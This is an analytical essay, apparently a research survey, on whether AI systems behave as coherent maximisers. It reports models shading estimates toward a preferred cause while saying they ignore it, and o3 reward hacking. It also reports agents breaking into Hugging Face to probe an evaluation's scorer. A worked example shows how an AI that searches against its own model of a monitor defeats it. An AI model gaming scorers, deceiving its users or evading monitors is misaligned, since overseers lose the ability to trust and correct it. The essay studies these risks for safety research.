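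GPT-4o's preference rankings appear stable within one question format, but it isn't safe to assume that they carry over to another. The rankings barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the labels or placed the questions after long software logs. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the countries whose people took the same survey. The two results are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice and averaged over both orders of the options, while Khan and colleagues changed how the models had to respond.

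Context can shift models' choices in ways that suggest they imitate people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) gave models a choice that included a premium option, along with cues that suggested buying for pleasure or for practical use. Every model chose the premium option more often with the pleasure cues. Some of this is reasonable, since an expensive product may be worth more as a treat. But paying with a gift card instead of a bank account also raised the rate of premium choices by 36%. Human shoppers are often influenced by which account the money comes from, but there is no obvious reason for a utility function over products and money to depend on it.

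### Whether preferences affect what models do

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models perform the tasks they chose, or at least begin them, because a model that only states its preferences never has to act on them. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, regardless of what produces it.

In one experiment, models chose between two amounts of the same work, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. For the same length of output, they chose the smaller amount more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer and tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The fitted effect implies that such a question would lose about 86% of comparisons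 with an otherwise similar one.

Nearly all the models' favourite questions were ones that Wang and colleagues had designed to produce the sort of text models write when they can write anything. The researchers call this a preference for "leisure". It could also mean that a model tends to choose the question whose answer it is already most likely to write, which would not require it to compare outcomes. The researchers argue that deliberate training does not easily explain many of the preferences they found, but they had no access to the models from before that training.

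Wang and colleagues also tested whether coherence rises with capability. For questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. When the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured the first or second position, this correlation weakened slightly to −0.60, but the correlation for professional tasks weakened to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. They prefer the results with all the models included, because a preference cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. But some of the apparent growth in coherence may come from models losing a crude habit of picking by position rather than acquiring a utility function.

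Models' actions are also a better guide to their choices than the preferences they state. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from actions with uncertain results, and these preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated ones did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of several games, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves.

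Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a preferred outcome would make a model work harder. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. Then each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. For each task, one version of the prompt promised an outcome the model had ranked highly and another promised one it had ranked low. Other pairs of prompts tested whether anything could change the quality of the work. Judges who could not see the prompts compared the results:

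| What the first prompt had | What the second prompt had | How often the first produced the better work |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked highly | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea for greater effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| A "world-class" role | A "skilled" role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No promised outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The plea had an effect, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. A ranking can therefore predict a model's choices very well without making the model work harder for the outcomes at the top. The models may also have given little weight to a promise in a prompt because nobody would keep it, although the harmful outcomes did make a difference.

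Other experiments found that models' values do affect their work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate number but also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause.

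In one case, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million spots. The summary of its reasoning shows successive estimates of 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that it was ignoring the bet. Betley and colleagues report that Claude models often adjust their estimates until they reach the side that benefits the good cause. This resembles a search more closely than anything in the studies of fitted utilities does, because the model produces several candidates and stops at one with a good result. But a habit of doubting any answer with an unwelcome consequence could produce the same pattern. That habit would require the model to tell good consequences from bad ones, but not to rank a range of outcomes.

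The same researchers asked models to choose at random between leisure activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

Differences between the tasks may explain why these results differ from Zhou and Ackerman's. In the giraffe task, models could secure the better outcome by changing a single number, and it was clear which outcomes were good and which were bad. Zhou and Ackerman's models had to write better prose for outcomes that often differed only in whose lives they would save. The quality of their work also changed when the outcome was plainly harmful. So models seem to respond to clear differences between good and bad, but there is little evidence that the finer rankings in a fitted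 utility function guide their behaviour.

### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

If a model competently pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should tend to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models many times on the same tasks and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

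Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the correct answer is 10, and a model answers 12, 12, 16 and 16 on four runs. Its average is 14, so its squared bias is 16. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so its variance is 4. The error is the sum of the two, 20, and error-incoherence is the variance's share of that, 4/20 or 20%. A second model answers 10, 10, 12 and 12. Its squared bias is 1, its variance is 1 and its error is 2, so its error-incoherence is 50%. The second model is more accurate and more consistent, but a larger share of its error comes from inconsistency.

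For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this split for probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar f) + \mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)]$$

The left side is the average cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. y is the correct answer, f gives the model's probabilities on one run, and f̄ is a kind of average over all the runs. D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance.

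The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually ran each task at least 30 times.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the rise was not due only to harder questions usually needing more reasoning. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although they were about as accurate on average.

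Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers came closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. Because the networks were trained to imitate an optimiser, the experiment can't show whether ordinary training produces one.

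Asking for more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. Averaging the probabilities from E attempts reduced it more, because the variance fell in proportion to 1/E. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, since it may be unable to undo one attempt before making another.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that optimisers of a fixed objective make up a tiny share of all possible dynamical systems, so we should not expect AI systems to become optimisers without considerable effort. But this share matters less than which systems training favours. Systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny share of all possible systems, and training produces them.

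Variance on test questions may also be weak evidence about goals. A student who badly wants to pass a chemistry exam may guess differently each time she is asked the same question because she doesn't know the answer. Her answers would have high variance even though her goal stayed the same.

An agent can also reach the same goal in different ways. A chess program may win every game with different moves, so the variance of its moves is a poor guide to whether it is trying to win. Hägele and colleagues avoid this problem in the software tasks by measuring which tests the finished code passes. For open-ended answers to the safety questions, however, they measure how much the text varies, and two different texts can express the same aim.

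The choice of tasks limits the conclusion further. Hägele and colleagues don't believe their tasks had a meaningful mismatch between the training objective and what people intended. Where there is such a mismatch, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable. Their results therefore make it less likely that a model will carry out one long plan without deviating from it, but they are much weaker evidence about how a model behaves when a wrong target is easier to reach than the right one.

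### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

A 2022 experiment shows this kind of consistent error. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who trained the cheese-seeking maze network, also trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

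*Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Here the agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but the coin had always been at the end of the level during training, so the two goals coincided. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the mistake less common.

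Like the agent that collected useless keys, this one did not need to search, because heuristics for moving right and jumping over obstacles would have been enough. The experiment showed that a trained network can competently pursue the wrong target, but not whether or how the network represented that target.

### Agents that pursue the score

Language-model agents can often find out how a program will score their work, which gives them another target besides the task. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The term covers behaviour both in training, where scores change the model's weights, and in evaluations, where they usually do not.

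METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In a broader set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR suggested that the rates might differ because the whole scoring function was visible to agents in many of the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, the model's answer was no every time.

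These answers make an innocent misunderstanding less likely, since the model could recognise the problem when asked. But they don't show that it considered the user's wishes while working. A model can have information that it doesn't use in a particular decision, as the experiments on rhyme showed.

The behaviour continued in newer models. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It reported that the model had cheated and that the estimates were not robust.

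A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and judged, in a report published in August, that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

Agreement among agents that can communicate is weaker evidence of a shared goal than agreement between independent runs would be, because communicating agents may copy a plan or correct one another's mistakes. Hägele and colleagues measured separate runs that could not influence one another, so a group of agents working towards a common end does not necessarily conflict with the prediction that failures will be scattered.

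The incident has at least three possible explanations. The agents may have wanted a high score for its own sake. They may have been trying to complete the task and wanted to know what would count as success. Or training may have strengthened a habit of investigating whatever does the scoring, and that habit was harmful in this setting. METR's finding about the agents' aim isn't enough to distinguish between these. Stealing the answers would have been clearer evidence that the agents wanted the score, because knowing how a scorer works is also useful to an agent that is unsure what its task requires.

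Experimenters could separate the explanations by changing what the agents know and what they can gain:

| Change to the evaluation | If the agent wants a high score | If it is trying to complete the task | If it follows a learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it convincingly that nobody will calculate a score | It loses interest in the scorer | It keeps working on the task | It still investigates the scorer |
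| Explain exactly what counts as success | It still cheats if cheating scores higher | It has no further reason to investigate | It may investigate anyway |
| Offer a way to cheat unlike any in training | It takes it once it understands the benefit | It ignores it | It probably overlooks it |

The available evidence counts most strongly against the idea that these agents were simply trying to do what their users wanted. The o3 model could recognise that its behaviour went against the user's wishes, and nobody could reasonably interpret an evaluation as including a break-in at another company. An agent could still have been trying to complete the task as it understood it, and given too little weight to limits that its users took for granted.

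A single fixed habit is also unlikely to explain the Hugging Face incident, because the agents had to adapt to an unfamiliar situation, which probably took some planning. But agents can plan flexibly towards an aim that arises only in certain contexts, and training on tasks with automatic scorers gives them many chances to acquire such an aim. Such an aim would also fit o3's much higher rate of cheating in the research tasks, if METR is right that the visible scoring function caused the difference.

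The most plausible reading is therefore that training has taught some agents to pursue the score when a task has one, and that they can plan to do so. This partly supports Christiano's expectation that training would favour attention to reward. It does not show that the agents value reward across situations, because all of these tasks included a scorer. An agent with a general desire for reward should also seek it in ordinary work with no apparent scorer.

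## Should alignment research target adversarial maximisers?

Agents that break into another company to study the system that scores them are already working against the people who set the test. Alignment researchers have to decide how far to generalise from this behaviour. They could assume that any sufficiently capable system will search for errors in whatever judges its plans, and trust only methods that would withstand that search. Or they could treat the adversarial maximiser as one possible kind of AI, perhaps an uncommon one, and spend more of their time on the systems that training produces.

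### Which systems the argument is about

The argument for targeting maximisers concerns systems that can pursue difficult goals in the world without help, at least as well as people can. Most people who make this argument don't claim that current language models are maximisers. A hand-written program that controls an enemy soldier in a video game is also AI, but nobody treats its harmlessness as evidence about superintelligence. On this view, today's models are by-products of an effort to build autonomous agents, and their good behaviour mainly shows that the effort hasn't succeeded yet.

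Defenders of the argument must also explain why autonomous agents would come to resemble maximisers. People hand over a task when they know what result they want but not how to get it. If a company asks an AI to halve the cost of making a drug, nobody can list the right steps in advance. The AI has to judge unfamiliar steps by their likely results, and find others when these fail. As training and competition remove conflicts among an agent's aims, they expect a utility function to describe its behaviour increasingly well. Developers may not need a new kind of model to build such agents. A short program can already prompt a language model repeatedly for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and carry out the answers.

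Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a version of the case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who criticised the book's central argument in an essay shortly before joining Anthropic, describes it as a worry about alien motives. On this view, training produces a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and these drives lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or in situations unlike those in training. This version is compatible with the untidy mixtures of heuristics and partial planning that researchers have found inside networks. It holds only if such a mixture leads to long-term aims that people would not share, and the system is able to act on them.

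The claim that current models are irrelevant is harder to accept in full. If good behaviour is always taken to show that a system isn't yet capable enough, no observation short of a superintelligence could count against the theory. The arguments for coherence also have no capability threshold. They apply to playing Go or writing a hundred lines of code as much as to running a company, so a weaker system should already show some of the predicted tendency. Carlsmith similarly complains that people who worry about alignment often treat a chatbot's strange outbursts as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating their rarity as evidence that it is easier.

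### Designing for the worst case

Some researchers would target maximisers even if such systems are unlikely, because a safeguard that catches accidental harm may not stop a system that searches for ways around it. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful plan in 10,000. If an AI produces 100 harmful plans by accident, there is about a 1% chance that the monitor misses at least one. If the AI instead looks for a plan the monitor will miss, and can test 50,000 candidates against its own model of the monitor, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, so its error rate on ordinary plans is a poor guide to how well it would do against an adversary.

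Nobody knows which case will apply. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which we live in one of two worlds, "Adversaria" or "Basinland". In Adversaria small flaws are fatal, while in Basinland a system that starts close enough to safe tends to settle there. The essay finds features of both worlds. It treats alignment as a problem of communication between agents whose starting beliefs may differ, and derives lower bounds on how hard alignment is without assuming anything about neural networks. It also identifies *corrigibility*, roughly a willingness to accept correction, as a target that behaves like a basin.

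A guarantee against every possible adversary may be impossible for any useful system, and researchers who insist on one could reject methods that would have been good enough for the systems people will actually build. It therefore helps to know when a system is most likely to act as an adversary. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a main system and a helper model that trains or checks it. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation, is more capable, or has more computation available for finding an exploit. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper is a tool that looks for mesa-optimisers inside the network.

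Gradient descent strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the grader made a mistake. This is true even if the trained network never searches for anything, so someone who doubts that networks contain maximisers still has good reason to make a training grader robust.

### The case for studying other kinds of system

Critics suspect that the maximiser became central partly because few people could imagine any other kind of general intelligence when writing about AI risk began. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined people using an AI to write software by giving it a formal criterion for a successful program. The AI might meet the criterion in a way nobody wanted, or eliminate anything that could interfere with its search for a solution. People now describe the program they want in ordinary language, and a language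 model usually interprets the request as they intended.

This is a fair point about how people give instructions. But training now uses formal criteria, such as programs that score the code models write, and models that reward hack satisfy these criteria in ways nobody wanted. Bostrom's example was partly right that this could happen, though it wrongly placed the criterion in the instructions people give.

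Another reason for doubt is that theoretical work on maximisers has made slow progress. Researchers hoped to start with an ideal expected utility maximiser and add realistic complications one at a time, much as physicists start with a frictionless surface and add friction. They got stuck on a group of problems known as *embedded agency*. Unlike the ideal agent, a real one is a small part of the world it reasons about, and its thinking takes time and has side effects. Critics conclude that the ideal was the wrong starting point. Some defenders think that a theory of how agents build simplified models of the world would solve these problems, but nobody has produced one.

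Today's most capable agents don't look much like maximisers either. Companies and countries pursue hard goals over decades, and none of them seems to care only about how matter is arranged on some future date. Many people refuse to lie even when they are sure that lying would help and nobody would find out. Defenders reply that people who pursue wealth or power single-mindedly do tend to get it. Critics say they haven't seen such people end up with much more than those who also have other interests. Both sides have offered only anecdotes.

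Cooperation may favour agents with scruples, because an agent that will do anything for its goal has trouble finding partners. But it would equally favour an agent that is honest only when others can check.

Alex Turner accepts that people will eventually have AI systems that carry out tasks autonomously, but he doesn't accept that these systems will have the internal structure that classic alignment theory describes. People often conflate the two claims. He argues that even if an agent's context-dependent values did settle into something like a utility function, the agent would choose that function to serve its existing values, so it would reject any function whose results it could foresee and disliked. Critics answer that such an agent could choose badly, that a function that suits the agent need not suit people, and that competition might rush the choice.

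Rohin Shah, who expects superintelligent AI to be goal-directed by default, wants researchers to look for alternatives. He suggests systems that follow instructions with common sense, and collections of narrow services that each work on a task for about an hour. Shah resists describing these systems as maximisers because people are then tempted to conclude that a slight error in what is maximised would be disastrous. A common answer is that a body of theory about goal-directed agents already exists, while researchers would have to build a theory of the alternatives from nothing. Defenders of research on maximisers also say that an optimiser with a fixed goal is the closest known thing to a mind that would keep its motives after thinking them over. Even if they are right, their argument applies more to what very advanced systems might become than to the systems researchers have to align first.

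### An agent that wants a high score

Someone can expect capable planners and still think that some designs needlessly create an adversary. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Turner and Garrett Baker examine designs with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose designers who want diamonds build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train an actor that cares only about high scores. By the 2019 definition, they have achieved inner alignment. But the actor doesn't want diamonds, so if some bizarre plan would trick the grader into giving an enormous score, the actor prefers it to any honest plan for making diamonds. The more capable the actor is, the more likely it is to find such a plan.

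Turner and Baker compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. *Evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, while *value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well. At first, nobody can tell them apart. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates his plans a little higher when they keep him near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time in the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. An equally clever value-child would have no reason to draw the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work.

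The argument is only about what the trained agent wants, so developers can still use scores in training. For example, an agent that gets a reward whenever it touches a diamond might come to want diamonds. The argument also doesn't depend on the agent tampering with equipment, since the grader could be a mathematical function or the opinion Albert Einstein would have formed of the plan. Turner and Baker's argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds the most fun, as long as the person wants a good afternoon and not a high rating.

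They extend the objection to an idealised agent that scores every possible plan with a fixed utility function. Suppose the function is the verdict of a group of people who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan. Some possible sequence of actions would probably damage their judgement and make them report a huge number. A simpler goal wouldn't help, because a grader for planting flowers has the same weakness as a grader for human happiness. Turner later allowed one exception. If the function gives 1 to a plan the designers have written down and 0 to everything else, no other plan can exploit it. But the designers must then already know the plan, which defeats the purpose of building a capable planner.

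Some people hope to keep an actor-grader design by making the grader more intelligent as the actor improves, arguing that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker answer that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and shapes the plan to deceive it. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and 90% confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter. His *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

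### How a wider search selects for errors

The argument relies on the *optimiser's curse*: anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose each plan has a true value v, and the grader adds an error e, so that the score is s = v + e. If v and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_v² and σ_e², the average error among plans with a given score is

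$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

If both variances are 1, half of any score is error on average. The top score among n plans averages √2 times m_n, where m_n is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning plan's expected error is half that, or m_n/√2. Since m_n is about 1.54 for ten plans and 3.24 for a thousand, the expected error roughly doubles, from 1.09 to 2.29.

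This is a mild problem, because the true value of the winning plan grows at the same rate. The agent will be disappointed, but it still does better by searching more. The picture changes if a few plans fool the grader completely. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is worthless but scores 20:

| Plans searched | True value, ordinary errors only | Error, ordinary errors only | True value, with rare fooling plans | Error, with rare fooling plans |
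|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.27 | 2.47 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 1.14 | 13.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 20.00 |

When fooling plans are rare, considering more plans improves the result up to a point and then ruins it. An agent that considers ten plans will almost never find a fooling one, but with a million it almost certainly will, and it will choose a fooling plan whenever it finds one. Tests with a thousand plans would give little warning, because the average true value of the chosen plan is only 0.02 lower than it would be without fooling plans.

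The standard remedy is to discount high estimates in proportion to how noisy they are. Here, that means halving every score, which makes the agent's expectations accurate for ordinary errors but doesn't change which plan ranks first. The agent would have to know that some plans fool the grader in order to avoid them. In this example, plans that don't fool the grader almost never score above 10, even among a million plans, so an agent that wanted diamonds and understood its grader could treat a score of 20 as a sign of error and look for another plan. An agent that wanted the score itself would have no reason to do this.

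Value-child escapes in this way in Turner's account. An agent that values diamonds uses its estimates as evidence about diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid lines of thought that would corrupt them. For example, it wouldn't imagine a highly persuasive superintelligence in enough detail for the imagined mind to persuade it, because it can predict that this wouldn't lead to more diamonds. The agent can still make mistakes, but it doesn't search for thoughts that would cause them.

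### Agents with the wrong values also select for errors

Several readers thought the problem remained in another form, because any agent that chooses among plans by its own estimates will favour plans it overestimates. One reader imagined value-child reading about the neuroscience of distraction and asking a friend to operate on his brain so that he could work harder, having badly overestimated the friend's chances of success. Turner agreed that this could happen, but insisted that making an error by accident is different from seeking one out.

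Shah objects that the agent's values could be wrong from the start. Suppose the developers reward the agent for making diamonds, but occasionally mistake a picture of diamonds for the real thing. Or suppose the agent's successful plans all began with the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and training strengthened that thought. Later the agent covers the universe in clear quartz. By its own standards it has made no mistake, so no amount of reflection will lead it to stop. Steve Byrnes similarly argued that Turner's design seems free of conflict only because the programmer's view is left out. The programmer would see the agent's clever way of making lots of "diamonds" as exploiting an error.

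We can put both sides into one equation. When an agent that values something estimates how good a plan p is, the estimate has three parts:

$$\hat u(p) = v(p) + d(p) + e(p)$$

Here v is how good the plan is by the designers' standards, d is how far the agent's standards depart from theirs, and e is the agent's own misjudgement. An agent that values diamonds has a reason to reduce e but not d, because d is part of what it wants. If one plan in 100,000 has an enormous d, a wide search will find it, just as in the table.

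Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. Two people who are fanatical about diamonds will both make diamonds, even if one prefers pink stones and the other white. Someone's liking for candy consists of thousands of small influences on what they do, and it would survive the loss of a few. Shah answers that he is worried about influences that point at the wrong thing, not about missing ones. He argues that the danger is greater because, as Turner himself emphasises, values direct the agent's search.

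One commenter argued that a grader design must be worse because its designers have to both specify the right standard and keep the actor from fooling the grader. Shah replied that the size of the problems matters more than their number. For instance, he would happily accept the small gap between his current values and what he would want on reflection. He also doubts that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, since some process had to select those plans. If training shaped that process to propose plans that score well, three proposals could be the product of a very wide search.

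Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to make a score an agent's ultimate goal. It doesn't show that an agent with values of its own will be safe, because that depends on how well training instils them. In practice, Shah and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Shah expects most systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals, and would use human oversight and interpretability to instil them. Turner agrees that such training would produce agents with direct goals, so he thinks researchers should spend less time on graders that nothing can fool and more on how each reward changes a network's motives.

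### Danger without a utility function

An agent doesn't need a utility function to be dangerous. An agent with conflicting aims could still take everything people own if it cared little about them or their property. Some of the sharpest critics of the focus on maximisers work on catastrophic risk from AI. They worry because resources are useful for many different goals, because training and markets may favour systems that seek power, and because people could gradually lose out to AI systems even if no single system wins. They regard the dangers of expected utility maximisation as a distraction from these risks. On their view, research should target competent systems with long-term goals, whether or not those goals fit a utility function.

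Carlsmith would avoid giving AI systems long-term goals where possible. He accepts that if an AI optimised extremely hard for long-term aims that were slightly wrong, people would find the resulting world almost worthless. He also thinks it quite plausible that current methods give AI systems strange motives. But he doesn't want anyone to build what Yudkowsky calls a *sovereign*, an AI trusted to shape the future without correction. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take control away from people. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely. For that, an AI's motives have to make it reject particular actions, such as resisting shutdown, but they don't have to rank possible futures.

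Such motives can be quite unlike human ones. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make on pictures designed to fool them, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI's aversion to rogue behaviour only has to work on the dangerous opportunities it meets. Carlsmith breaks the AI's choice of whether to go rogue into four parts: how satisfied it is with the best option that isn't rogue, how strongly it objects to rogue actions as such, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. Strange long-term aims increase the desire for power, but developers can also work on the other three.

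Carlsmith adds a reason to expect human concepts to influence AI motives. Evolution couldn't have made people care directly about genetic fitness, because for most of history nobody had the concept. Language models, however, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text before developers start to shape their behaviour. Knowing what honesty means makes it an easier target for training, though it doesn't make a system honest. Carlsmith also finds that when models have misbehaved so far, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as completing the task, rather than in pursuit of a bizarre long-term goal.

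Under this proposal, an AI with even some long-term aims may still act as an adversary by searching for a plan that its objections don't quite cover. Alignment researchers call such a plan the *nearest unblocked strategy*. For example, an AI that is averse to lying might still mislead people by staying silent. Carlsmith admits that his argument doesn't remove this problem, or the risk that an AI only pretends to have the right motives. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people, and would prefer to use systems of intermediate ability to help with safety research, then move quickly to a safer arrangement.

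Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, has publicly taken a middle position. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he warned of serious and imminent risks in a January essay. In the same essay, he rejects the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", and says that Anthropic's research on introspection and on the characters its models adopt has found something much more complicated. Readers accused him of attacking a position that nobody holds, though a commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology* defended him. A better objection is that an agent with complicated motives can still find power useful. Amodei's observation is evidence against single-minded maximisers, but much weaker evidence against the broader worry about competent systems with long-term goals.

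### Where the sides part

The most important disagreement is over what happens to mixed motives as systems become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting behaviour to turn catastrophic, and many defenders of the maximiser model expect the motives themselves to become more unified. Turner expects context to keep mattering, at least until an agent can reflect on its own values. Carlsmith's hope depends on a further premise, that objections to certain actions can stay strong while the ability to plan around them grows. Each premise makes predictions about systems that developers have yet to build:

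| What researchers could observe | If systems approach adversarial maximisers | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The same system on unrelated tasks | One set of aims explains more and more of its choices | Its aims continue to depend on the task and the prompt |
| A rule that blocks the best route to a goal | More capable systems find more ways around it | More capable systems follow its purpose at least as reliably |
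| A grader with a known flaw | Systems seek the flaw out, even without training on similar flaws | Systems exploit it mainly where training rewarded something similar |
| Errors on hard tasks | They increasingly point in the same direction | They remain scattered |

The two sides disagree most openly on the last row. Hägele and colleagues start from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess theory of intelligence", which suggests that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less well. The maximiser argument implies the opposite. The evidence so far doesn't settle the disagreement, because fitted preferences become more consistent in larger models while errors on long tasks become more scattered.

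Some defenders also predict that good behaviour will break down once a system could get away with taking control. Nobody can safely check this in advance, because people may no longer be able to correct a system in that position. Tests on weaker systems can make the prediction more or less plausible but can't rule it out. This is the best argument for keeping some research aimed at the worst case, but it doesn't justify treating every system as an adversary in every respect. Treating a system as an adversary makes most sense when it is trained on a score, or when it is a capable agent that knows what will judge its plans and could gain by fooling it.

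## Alignment methods and what each assumes about internal search

Some alignment methods work only if a network makes decisions in a particular way, while others change its training or test its behaviour regardless of how it decides. The most demanding proposal needs a network that meets all six conditions for internal search and has a goal researchers can rewrite. At the other extreme, researchers have tested one method on agents that are only lookup tables.

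### Redirecting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes aligning an AI by editing its goal directly. Researchers would find the network's internal concept that matches what they want, such as the user's intentions, then find its search process and set the target to that concept. Wentworth expects that in practice they would have to build the target from the network's own concepts, and repeat the edit during training so that the AI never becomes capable while it still has the wrong goal.

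If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, because researchers would set the mesa-objective themselves. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

The planner in the six-square maze is the kind of system the method needs, because it still reached the exit after the exit moved. No network that researchers have examined so far fits the method as clearly. Edits to the cheese-seeking maze network changed where it went, but nobody has shown that it searches. The Sokoban network does something close to search, but it has no known component that could be given a goal unrelated to moving boxes.

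Rohin Shah doubted in the comments that powerful systems will depend on a search of this kind. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then the part that proposes the plans matters more than the criterion that picks one. Shah also prefers methods that benefit from weaker tools, such as *debate*, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge. A debater that can only show which of its opponent's neurons are active could still warn that the opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Someone who wants to redirect a search can't use such partial information.

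Redirecting the search is straightforward when the whole system is one search, but not when search is a subroutine. Suppose a cleaning robot has a route planner, and another part of the robot calls it with a new destination each time, first a can, then the bin, then the charger. If researchers fix the planner's target as the charger, the robot drives to the charger and stays there. If they leave the planner alone, the robot's goals still come from a part they haven't changed.

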